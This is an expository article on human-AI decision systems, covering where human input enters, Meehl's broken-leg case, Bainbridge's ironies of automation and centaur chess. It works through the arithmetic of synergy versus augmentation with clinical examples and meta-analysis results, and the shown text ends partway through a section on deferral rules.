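# Human-AI decision systems: designing them, testing them, and how human input changes what the AI does

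## What a human-AI decision system is and where human input enters

A human-AI decision system is a system whose outcome depends on both the output of an AI model and the input of a person, given once or continuously. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which its developers adjust using data in a process called training. A bank officer who grants or refuses a loan after reading a computed credit score is part of a human-AI decision system. So is a programmer who lets an AI agent edit files and stops it when it goes wrong. Someone who marks an email as "not spam" is also part of one, because this supplies an example for training the next version of the filter.

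Human-AI decision systems often include a person because that person has information about the case that the model didn't receive. Sometimes they include one because a law or professional rule requires someone to answer for the result, or because the model needs examples to learn from. Each reason calls for human input at a different stage, and the stage limits what the person can change.

### Three points of entry

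*Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a dermatologist who screens images for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with the help of an image-reading model. The clinic described here and its numbers are invented to extend that example. The clinic's tool scores each photograph of a mole from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of melanoma and recommends a biopsy at 0.20 or above.

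Human input can enter at a single decision. Suppose a tool gives a photograph of a patient's mole a score of 0.12 and recommends no biopsy. The dermatologist hears that the mole bled last week and orders one anyway. This takes minutes and changes the outcome for one patient. The override doesn't change the model, so the next patient with a similar photograph will get a similar score.

**Human input can enter while the AI acts.** Suppose the clinic also lets the tool work through 400 photographs overnight, ask patients for sharper pictures and book appointments. A nurse on duty can make the tool wait for permission before it cancels a booking (an approval prompt), replace an action it has chosen (an override), or give it a new instruction, such as putting patients over seventy first. This input takes effect within seconds or minutes and lasts for the rest of the run. If the nurse steps in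 after 150 photographs, up to 250 patients may get a different appointment. The next night the tool starts as before, unless someone has saved the instruction.

Human input can enter through training. Over six months the dermatologists correct 2,000 of the tool's readings, and the supplier retrains the model on them. Sixty of the corrections concern dark moles on the soles of the feet, which the tool had rated harmless. After retraining, the tool scores such moles 0.25 instead of 0.10 and recommends a biopsy. If 20 clinics run the new version and each sees 50 such moles a month, 1,000 patients a month get a different recommendation, 950 of them at clinics whose doctors corrected nothing. Corrections, including mistaken ones, take weeks or months to have an effect, but they then affect every place where the model runs. They can also change its readings of kinds of image that nobody corrected,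 because all its readings depend on the same set of numbers.

One human act can enter at two of these points. The biopsy order for the mole that scored 0.12 is a decision about one patient, but once the supplier stores the order and trains the model on it, it also affects how the model scores later moles. The dermatologist may not know this, and the photograph does not show the bleeding that prompted the order.

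### Policy, reward signal and reinforcement learning

To train an image reader, developers show the model a photograph with the right answer and adjust the model's numbers so that its output comes closer to that answer. A tool that acts over many steps is harder to train this way, because often nobody can say which single action was right. In those cases, developers use reinforcement learning.

A policy is the rule an AI uses to pick an action in each situation. In the clinic it would turn "blurred photograph, patient aged 71, free slot on Thursday" into, for example, "ask for a new photograph". Usually the rule is a trained network, and no one has written it down. The reward signal is the number the model is trained to increase. In their chess paper *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) set it at 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

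Reinforcement learning runs the policy many times, records the rewards, and makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Suppose the clinic's tool receives 1,000 blurred photographs, asks for a new picture in half the cases, and books an appointment straight away in the rest. If the average reward is 0.7 for asking and 0.4 for booking, training makes the tool ask more often, without anyone having to explain why asking is better.

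Someone has to choose what earns the reward, and the reward often comes from human input. If a clinic gives a reward of 1 whenever a nurse leaves a booking unchanged, training favours bookings that nurses leave unchanged. Some of these bookings are good, but others are just tedious to change, and both kinds earn the same reward.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The question of when a person should overrule a calculation predates machine learning. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave it its lasting form in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula or table built from past cases produces the forecast. Many psychologists of the time doubted that a formula could apply to an individual. Gordon Allport called it a fallacy to conclude that a particular delinquent from a broken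 home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending because 80 percent of such delinquents reoffend.

Meehl sided largely with the formulas but allowed an exception for when an observer knows a decisive fact that is too rare to have been included in the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90 percent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the equation.

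People also overrule the formula when there is no broken leg. For example, suppose the formula predicts a visit on 100 evenings and is right on 90, with a broken leg causing one of the ten misses. An observer who overrules the formula only on that evening raises the number of correct forecasts to 91. An observer who also overrules it on 19 other evenings, chosen on hunches no better than chance, corrects about 3 forecasts in total but makes about 17 wrong, which lowers the number to about 75.

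Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites a count of 136 later studies from many fields. No more than 5 percent of them favoured the clinician over the formula. But the count doesn't show how well clinicians would do if they started from the formula's answer and departed from it only for a real exception like the broken leg.

### Bainbridge and the operator who watches

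Unlike Meehl's forecaster, who has one case and time to think, pilots and chemical plant operators deal with a machine that keeps acting. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what is left for them to do. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and few designers have planned any support for those tasks. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

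Bainbridge argued that this arrangement undermines the skills it relies on. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may handle the plant like a novice. Judgement also requires a current picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form one, but an operator facing a sudden failure has to act without it. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

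She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her argument rests on industrial experience and on experiments with displays simpler than an AI agent's log of actions. Still, her account of attention and fading skill does not depend on the machine being old.

### Chess with computers

Chess has the longest record of people and strong programs deciding together. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, described how this began in The New York Review of Books in 2010. In 1998 he beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. A month later they played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer during the game. It ended 3–3 because the computers cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament admitted any mixture of people and programs.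 Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with strong machines, and Kasparov credited their method of working with the programs.

Shoresh and Loewenstein note that human-computer teams, nicknamed centaurs, consistently won the eight freestyle chess events held between 2005 and 2008. It is less clear that the teams chose better moves than programs did alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade the teams' moves against those of programs playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for agreement with Stockfish's preferred move, but their average error per move was slightly higher than the programs'.

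Correspondence chess, whose rules allow engines and give players days to think, changed as engines improved. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls winning a 2017 game with a prepared move whose strength people and programs had both missed, because a shallow search suggested that it lost a piece. Such finds became very rare after engines based on neural networks arrived. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and 10 wins in the next final. All 10 wins resulted from one finalist's death, and ten players shared the title.

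Those draws show that finalists could no longer gain an edge over opponents with similar tools. They don't show whether the humans helped or harmed their engines, because no engine played alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to compare teams with their better member playing alone. A program trained to imitate strong amateurs took the human's place, and its partner was an engine that had learned only by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" program picked one of their moves. When the partners were roughly equal in strength, the better one alone scored 0.40 points a game against a fixed opponent, and the team scored 0.54 under a manager trained by reinforcement learning. As the researchers substituted stronger engines, the gain shrank and then disappeared. A manager that could simulate the rest of the game found considerable gains even in the most unequal team,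 which suggests that the weaker partner still had good moves to offer but managers without that ability could not tell which ones they were.

According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, once the machine is far stronger, a person who intervenes in its moves has few chances left to improve them and as many as before to make them worse. The useful human work shifts to choosing, configuring and tuning the programs. This role may also be temporary. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes the choice between engines that centaur players used to make. As models improve, human-AI combinations in other fields therefore have to be rechecked for synergy, which means doing better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

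### A taxonomy of hybrid decision-making

Punzi and colleagues sort what they call hybrid decision-making systems by how closely human and machine work together. In *human overseeing*, which they consider the simplest and most widely used arrangement, the machine makes a prediction and the human accepts it or substitutes another. For example, a dermatologist might see the tool's reading and disagree with it.

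In *learning to abstain*, a routing rule assigns each case to the machine or to the human, and whichever receives it predicts independently. The handover to the human is a deferral. The authors write the rule as a function g(x) that equals 0 when the machine should handle case x and 1 when the human should. In simplified form, the loss that the designers try to minimise is

L(x) = (1 − g(x)) · L_machine(x) + g(x) · L_human(x)

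where each L on the right is the expected cost of letting that party decide. Suppose the tool misreads 30 percent of blurred photographs and the dermatologist 10 percent, and the clinic values the dermatologist's time at the equivalent of another 5 points. A blurred photograph then costs 0.30 with the machine and 0.15 with the human, so it goes to the human. A sharp one that the tool misreads 4 percent of the time stays with the machine.

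In *learning together*, the human and the machine exchange information over repeated rounds. The machine outputs its reasoning, the human corrects it, and the machine learns from the correction.

The scheme overlaps only partly with the three points of entry. Overseeing and abstaining both concern single decisions, but differ in who picks the cases that the human decides. Learning together also involves training. The survey concentrates on models that classify, so it has no separate category for supervising a machine while it acts, which is Bainbridge's subject. Its coverage is also uneven, with 100 selected papers on abstention but only representative works on learning together.

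### The objection to "human in the loop"

Companies and regulators often describe all these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that the phrase reassures people without telling them what the human does. They trace the image to remote-controlled machinery, where an operator receives sensor readings and sends back instructions. The operator's normal job in such a control loop is to act, whereas someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague receives information without being expected to act on it. A clinic can therefore use the phrase truthfully when its staff are only kept informed, and patients may think it means that staff help control what happens.

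A doctor who signs off 400 readings in an hour spends nine seconds on each, yet the clinic can still report that a human reviewed every result. Wilson and colleagues add that the law can encourage such arrangements. Some protections in the EU's data protection regulation apply only where a decision rests solely on automated processing, so a nominal human role may remove them. Their paper is a conceptual argument without measurements, but they propose surveys and workplace observation to find out how often people in these roles actually intervene.

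They do accept that there is a real loop in one kind of system, where people's corrections go back into training. But they write that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". Oversight requires someone who can notice that a decision is wrong in time to stop or reverse it. A correction used for training changes later versions of the model but not the original decision. If the clinic's tool misses a melanoma in March, retraining it in June does not help that patient. They also consider such learning systems far from deployment wherever the stakes are high. That looks too sweeping for language models, which developers already train on users' ratings. This practice makes it more pressing to ask their first recommended question, whether the human acts during training or during the decision. If the human acts during the decision, they would then ask what effect the human has and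 what evidence there is for it.

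## Working out whether a combination can beat the human or the AI alone

To find out what effect the human has, designers need to score the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same kind of case. Suppose dermatologists classify 80 percent of a set of moles correctly on their own and 84 percent with an AI tool's help. This improvement over the human alone is called augmentation. But if the tool alone classifies 85 percent correctly, the clinic would have had more right answers without the dermatologists. Synergy would require the two together to score above 85 percent, better than either alone.

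Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that many studies look only for augmentation. Vaccaro et al. accept augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems usually have synergy in mind, because otherwise they could use the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

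### Eight patterns of right and wrong

The conditions for synergy follow from a record of who was right in each case. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. For each case, they record whether the human's own judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. This gives eight patterns, such as 010, where only the AI was right and the final decision followed the human.

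The table applies the scheme to 1,000 invented cases. The human and the AI are both right in 700, only the AI is right in 150, only the human in 100, and neither in 50. So the human alone gets 800 right and the AI alone gets 850. Anna and Ben are equally accurate without the AI, and differ only in how often they stick to a wrong answer when the AI has the right one.

| Pattern | Human | AI | Final decision | Anna | Ben |
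|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 50 | 50 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 60 | 80 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 90 | 70 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 30 | 30 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 70 | 70 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | right | right | right | 700 | 700 |

The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the second group from the first cancels the patterns they share:

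gain over the AI = Pr(101) − Pr(010) + Pr(001) − Pr(110)

The human is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111, so in the same way:

gain over the human = Pr(011) − Pr(100) + Pr(001) − Pr(110)

Now suppose the final decision never departs from an answer on which both parties agree. Patterns 001 and 110 then never occur, which leaves:

gain over the AI = Pr(101) − Pr(010)

gain over the human = Pr(011) − Pr(100)

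A combination beats the AI alone when the AI is wrong more often than right in the cases where the human's answer is chosen over the AI's. Campagner and colleagues call this human correction. It beats the human alone when the human is wrong more often than right in the cases where the AI's answer is chosen over the human's, which they call algorithmic correction. Synergy requires both, but if the AI is more accurate than the human, only human correction needs checking, because a combination that beats the AI also beats the human.

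Anna gains 70 − 60 = 10 cases over the AI and 90 − 30 = 60 over her own unaided score. She gets 860 right, which is synergy. Ben gains 70 − 30 = 40 over his unaided score but loses 80 − 70 = 10 against the AI. He gets 840 right, which is augmentation without synergy. In a real trial of this size, Anna's lead of ten over the AI could easily be chance, since it rests on 130 overrides that split 70 to 60.

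Only the AI is right in 150 cases, and only the human is right in 100. To beat the AI, the person must therefore keep right answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they keep wrong ones. Anna meets this condition because she keeps 70 percent of her right answers and 40 percent of her wrong ones, a ratio of 1.75. Ben's ratio of about 1.3 is too low.

The required ratio rises as the AI improves. Suppose a new version of the tool is right in 920 cases. Anna gets 180 of those wrong, and she is right in only 60 of the cases the AI gets wrong, so she now needs a ratio above 3. If she behaves exactly as before, she rescues 42 cases and spoils 72, and the combination is right in 890 cases, compared with 920 for the AI alone. The upgrade turns her contribution from a gain into a loss, although her skill and habits are the same.

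Researchers often aim for appropriate reliance, which Campagner and colleagues define as accepting correct advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting incorrect advice more often than accepting it. A person can meet this definition without achieving synergy. Suppose someone working with the original tool wrongly kept their own view in 72 of the 150 cases and rightly kept it in 70 of the 100. They would meet both requirements but get only 848 right.

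Choosing between the human's and the AI's answers also has a ceiling. A person who always picked the right party would get 950 of the original 1,000 cases right, because both parties are wrong in the other 50. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes using the better party on each case as the benchmark, and proves that a system which only chooses between the two answers can never beat it. This seems too strict as a definition of success, since a clinic that went from 850 to 950 would count as having achieved nothing, but it is very useful as a ceiling. Designers can calculate it from the two parties' separate answers before they build any way of combining them. If it is barely above the AI's own score, choosing between answers can produce little synergy.

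### Why accuracy scores cannot guarantee synergy

Scores of 800 and 850 can come from very different overlaps. The human might be right only in cases that the AI also gets right. Both would then be right in 800 cases, the AI alone in 50, the human alone in none and neither in 150, and every override that changed the AI's answer would be a mistake. A rule for combining the answers that uses only the overall scores of 80 and 85 percent would be the same in this situation as in Anna's, so it cannot guarantee synergy.

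Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that the problem remains even if both parties state how confident they are in each case. They assume that both parties are calibrated, meaning that of the cases to which a party assigns a probability of 80 percent, 80 percent are positive. The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, for instance by averaging them or following the more confident party. If such a rule never does worse than the *less* accurate party in any possible situation, it must essentially always follow the same party.

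An invented example, built on the construction in their proof, shows how averaging can fail. A specialist clinic examines 110 very suspicious moles:

- 20 are harmless. The AI puts the probability of melanoma at 80 percent and the dermatologist puts it at one third.
- 80 are melanomas. The AI says 80 percent and the dermatologist is certain.
- 10 are melanomas. The AI is certain and the dermatologist says one third.

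The AI and the dermatologist are both calibrated. The AI gives a melanoma probability of 80 percent for 100 moles, of which 80 are melanomas, and the dermatologist gives a probability of one third for 30 moles, of which 10 are melanomas. The AI alone calls every mole a melanoma and is right 90 times. The dermatologist alone is right 100 times. Averaging their probabilities gives more than one half for every mole, so the average is also right 90 times.

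If we add another 110 moles with the roles reversed, each party alone gets 190 of the 220 right, but averaging gets only 180, and so does following the more confident party. Yet a clinic with a record of past cases could see that the mole is harmless whenever one party says 80 percent and the other says one third. A rule trained on that record would get all 220 right.

A party's calibrated confidence measures how often it is right, but not how often it is right *when the other party disagrees*, which the theorem identifies as the missing information. Peng and colleagues identify two things that can make up for this. One is independence between the parties' errors, which we cannot assume when a human and an AI look at the same case. The other is data on how both parties' answers and the true outcomes occur together.

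They also find an exception when a calibrated party is completely certain. That party is always right, so the rule can safely follow it, but the guarantee doesn't hold at 95 percent confidence. This suggests giving one party the decision and letting the other overrule only obvious errors, which is close to Meehl's broken-leg case.

Campagner and colleagues describe the theorem as concerning rules that use only overall accuracy, but it covers more than that. It shows only that no rule can come with a guarantee for all situations. A particular rule can still achieve synergy in a particular clinic, but the clinic has to collect joint data to find out whether it does. The proof also applies only to yes-or-no answers scored as right or wrong. For numerical forecasts scored by squared error, averaging the human's and the AI's forecasts is guaranteed to do no worse than the worse of the two.

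Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show how the distribution of errors matters when a person blends two estimates instead of choosing between them. They divide cases into kinds within which each party's average error, or loss, is constant. For each kind of case, a is the algorithm's loss, h is the unaided human's, and w is the weight from 0 to 1 that the combination places on the human. The combined loss is (1 − w)·a + w·h. Rearranged, this gives:

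average gain over the algorithm = average of w · (a − h)

In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors alone have an average error of 0.75 grades, and the algorithm alone has an average error of 0.50. Patient records are of two equally common kinds, and the algorithm is better on one while the doctors are better on the other. In one scenario, the doctors give more weight to whichever party is worse on each kind, and the combined error is 0.79, worse than either alone. Giving more weight to the better party instead lowers the error to 0.53. This is augmentation only, because the combination beats the doctors alone but not the algorithm alone.

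In another scenario, the weights stay the same but the losses vary more, at 1.15 and 0.35 for the doctors and 0.20 and 0.80 for the algorithm. The average gain over the algorithm is then 0.5 × [0.25 × (0.20 − 1.15) + 0.75 × (0.80 − 0.35)], or 0.05 grades. The combined loss is 0.45, so there is synergy. Each party's average loss is the same in all three scenarios.

The formula also shows that, under these assumptions, synergy is impossible if the algorithm is at least as good as the person on every kind of case, because no term in the average can be positive. If the person gives their own view the same weight every time, the gain is that weight multiplied by the difference in average loss, which is zero or negative when the algorithm is better on average. A doctor who always splits the difference therefore cannot produce synergy. Synergy is still possible when the human and the algorithm find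 the same cases hard, provided that the gap in their performance varies enough between cases and the weights follow it.

In this model, synergy makes decisions worse for some patients. If the combination improved on the unaided human for every kind of record, the algorithm would have to be better than the human on every kind, and the combination could not then beat the algorithm. In the scenario with synergy, the doctors' loss falls from 1.15 to 0.44 on one kind of record but rises from 0.35 to 0.46 on the other. If the second kind belongs mainly to one group of patients, their care gets worse even though the average improves.

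### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues measured how often synergy appears in practice. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74 that reported all three scores, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effects. To pool results measured in different units, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

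On average across the experiments, the combinations did better than humans alone (g = +0.64, a medium to large effect), which is augmentation. There was no synergy on average, because the combinations did worse than whichever party was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. When the human alone was better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), even though it improved on the human alone by more than in the average experiment (g = +0.74).

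One research team in the sample ran the same experimental design on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. On detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and people with the AI scored 69 percent, four points below the AI alone. On classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81 percent and people with the AI scored 90 percent, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. That is plausible but untested in these data, since the experimenters did not assign people to be stronger or weaker than the AI. Part of the explanation may be arithmetic, because stronger people have more right answers to contribute and fewer wrong ones to stick with, so the combination can do well even if they are less skilled at choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

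The combination did worse than the better party alone in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but better in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19). The gain for creation tasks rests on only 34 effects and its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work suits a division of labour in which the human supplies the idea and the AI fills in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each party in advance, and their average effect was positive but far too uncertain to support a conclusion. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference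 on average.

Nearly all the variation between effects (97.7 percent) reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average effect of −0.23 predicts little about any particular system. The review leaves out tasks that the human or the AI cannot do alone, where a combination might be most valuable.

### Seven clinical datasets and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues counted the eight patterns in seven sets of medical decisions. Clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used real AI systems, while the researchers simulated the AI's advice in the other five. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, cover the cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed.

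| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own wrong answer | Kept own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 238 of 284 (84%) | 202 of 223 (91%) |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 102 of 173 (59%) | 71 of 83 (86%) |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 649 of 1,025 (63%) | 410 of 485 (85%) |
| Endoscopy: small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 350 of 534 (66%) | 336 of 397 (85%) |
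| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 345 of 519 (66%) | 494 of 635 (78%) |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 251 of 1,078 (23%) | 954 of 1,494 (64%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 9 of 47 (19%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |

Synergy appeared in the last three, the only ones where the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. That matches the split in the meta-analysis. In the other four, algorithmic correction held but human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from stepping in, so nobody catches its mistakes.

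Their own counts suggest a different cause. In the four datasets without synergy, clinicians who had the right answer when the AI was wrong kept it 85 to 91 percent of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they also kept their own answer 59 to 84 percent of the time. This underreliance prevented synergy, and encouraging these clinicians to resist the AI more would probably have lowered their scores. Indiscriminate overriding does more harm when the AI is stronger, but these clinicians did not miss synergy by deferring too much. Everyone had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have contributed to the underreliance.

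The colitis and small-bowel studies illustrate how much the result depends on the mix of cases. Clinicians in both kept about 66 percent of their wrong answers. The colitis study had more cases that only the clinician got right than cases that only the AI got right, and the combination came out ahead. In the small-bowel study, cases that only the AI got right were more common, and the combination did slightly worse than the AI even though the clinicians kept more of their right answers than those in the colitis study.

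Some of the gain came from cases in which the human and the AI were both wrong at first. In the colitis study, there were 70 more correct final decisions than correct first answers from clinicians. Of these, 33 came from resolving disagreements well and 37 from abandoning an answer on which the clinician and the AI agreed. The largest gain, about nine percentage points, was on spinal X-rays, despite 16 cases in which both were right at first and the clinician ended up wrong. That result is based on 288 decisions about only 12 images.

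Campagner and colleagues' conditions follow by arithmetic from the definition of synergy, so any correctly counted dataset would be consistent with them. The datasets they present as empirical validation instead show how often clinicians meet the conditions in practice, and which patterns occur when they don't.

### Experiments with language models

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used simple classifiers, which sort cases into fixed categories. Later reviews have not produced equivalent numbers for large language models, the text-generating systems behind current chatbots. *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, by Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, reviews studies from 2018 to 2024 and identifies 24 factors that affect joint performance and each other. This qualitative synthesis is useful as a list of things that can go wrong, but it does not estimate how large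 the effects are.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects individual experiments with differing results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for physicians without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, 16 points above the physicians who could consult it. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, however, people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone in a controlled setting.

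Workplace experiments usually don't measure how well the AI does alone, so they can test only for augmentation, meaning whether people do better with AI than without it, and they don't always find it. Consultants with AI help completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster on work within the AI's abilities, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly on a task just outside those abilities. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The models in both studies are now far out of date, and the programmers' result in particular may not hold for current ones. The programmers' mistaken belief is a good reason to measure augmentation instead of asking users about it.

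Language models also tend to make errors on the same questions as people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human and model predictions on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found that their errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors others might have missed weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

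When the human and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong, there are fewer cases where one can correct the other. Suppose the human still scores 800 and the AI 850, but both are right in 780 cases, only the AI in 70, only the human in 20, and neither in 130. The most the combination can get right falls from 950 to 870. To beat the AI alone, a person who disagrees with it must now keep right answers at more than 3.5 times the rate at which they keep wrong ones, up from 1.5 times.

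Byun and Wilder also show why it matters that users seldom know how good a model is at their particular task. Someone who knew exactly how the model's predictions related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them. Someone who knows only that the model is better than useless can be sure of benefiting when its errors are negatively correlated with their own. When the errors are positively correlated, the benefit is guaranteed only if the model is better, or the person's own judgement worse, in proportion to the correlation. The case for using the AI then depends less on complementary strengths than on the human's weakness. These conditions concern improvement over the human alone, and synergy is a stricter standard because the combination must also beat the AI alone.

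### When the AI is far ahead

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests, weighing what each test would reveal against its cost. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the results on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system was right in 83 percent of them, compared with 22 percent for physicians without reference materials and 36 percent for physicians with textbooks and internet search. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

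Microsoft describes the system as one that helps medical staff reach a diagnosis step by step. But 박 reports scores only for the system alone and for physicians alone. Without a score for physicians using the system, we cannot calculate either augmentation or synergy.

The two scores allow an estimate of how much a physician who reviews the system's diagnosis could improve the result. In 100 very hard cases, the system misses 17. If its errors were independent of the physicians', the physicians would be right in 36 percent of those 17, or about 6. Always choosing the correct diagnosis when either had it would then raise the score from 83 to about 89. If physicians and the system tend to fail on the same cases, the possible gain is smaller.

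Physicians could use that room for improvement only if they rarely overruled the system when it was right. On the same assumption, the system alone is right in about 53 of the 100 cases. Physicians who kept 80 percent of their right answers would correct about 5 of the system's errors. To do better than the system alone, they would have to wrongly overrule it in fewer than one in ten of the 53 cases it gets right. In the seven datasets, clinicians kept their own wrong answers in 19 to 84 percent of the cases where the AI was right.

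The estimate depends on who the human is. The comparison physicians were generalists, but in a hospital specialists or teams would handle cases this hard, as 박 notes, citing TechCrunch. A specialist might recognise more of the 17 that the system missed. The test was also a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The findings in a simulated case are already on file for whoever asks, whereas on a ward someone has to notice that a patient is confused about their medication or is leaving something out. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, which would supply the missing score for the combination if it included a group of physicians using the system.

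### What accuracy on fixed tasks leaves out

Having little room for synergy does not settle whether a person should be involved. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to treating synergy as the gold standard for these systems. It is a relative measure, so a poor doctor and a poor model can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It does not measure fairness between groups, robustness when conditions change, or accountability for the result. People can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whom to believe about a current patient. They would keep past synergy as one piece of evidence, among others, that a way of working is reliable.

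They also want researchers to report the size of any gain and the resources it takes. If Anna spends three minutes reviewing each case, her ten extra correct cases in 1,000 take 50 hours, or five hours each. That may be worthwhile for detecting melanomas but would be a waste for sorting invoices. Even with melanomas, a clinic might find more by spending those hours examining patients who would otherwise wait.

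According to Margondai and colleagues, people contribute largely outside the decision itself, by specifying what the system should aim for, handling exceptions, checking results where errors have serious consequences, and taking responsibility for those results. In an experiment with a fixed question and a known answer, the researchers have already specified the aim. Such an experiment cannot measure the value of a doctor realising that a patient would refuse the treatment indicated by a correct diagnosis.

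This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it does not support keeping a human reviewer *for accuracy* where the AI is well ahead. Margondai and colleagues conclude that on such decision tasks, the human's contribution has repeatedly been negative unless someone designed the collaboration deliberately. Having a person present doesn't automatically bring the other benefits either. A hospital that keeps a doctor in the process to protect patients from unfair treatment can check whether the doctor's overrides reduce the gap in errors between groups, as well as whether they make the diagnoses more accurate.

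## Deciding which cases go to the human

A person who reviews every answer from a more accurate AI has to spot its mistakes, and people rarely do this well enough to beat the AI alone. Deferral avoids this by assigning each case to the human or the AI in advance. It can produce synergy even when the AI is more accurate overall, provided designers can identify a group of cases on which the human is better.

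### From a confidence threshold to a comparison

Most classifiers give each answer a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The simplest deferral rule sends the human every case with a confidence below a set threshold. Suppose a clinic wants to choose that threshold. It takes 1,000 old photographs with known diagnoses and sorts them into three bands by the AI's confidence. A dermatologist then reads them all without seeing the AI's answers.

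| AI's confidence | Photographs | AI right | Human right | Effect of sending the band to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 588 (98%) | 552 (92%) | −36 |
| Medium | 300 | 255 (85%) | 264 (88%) | +9 |
| Low | 100 | 60 (60%) | 80 (80%) | +20 |

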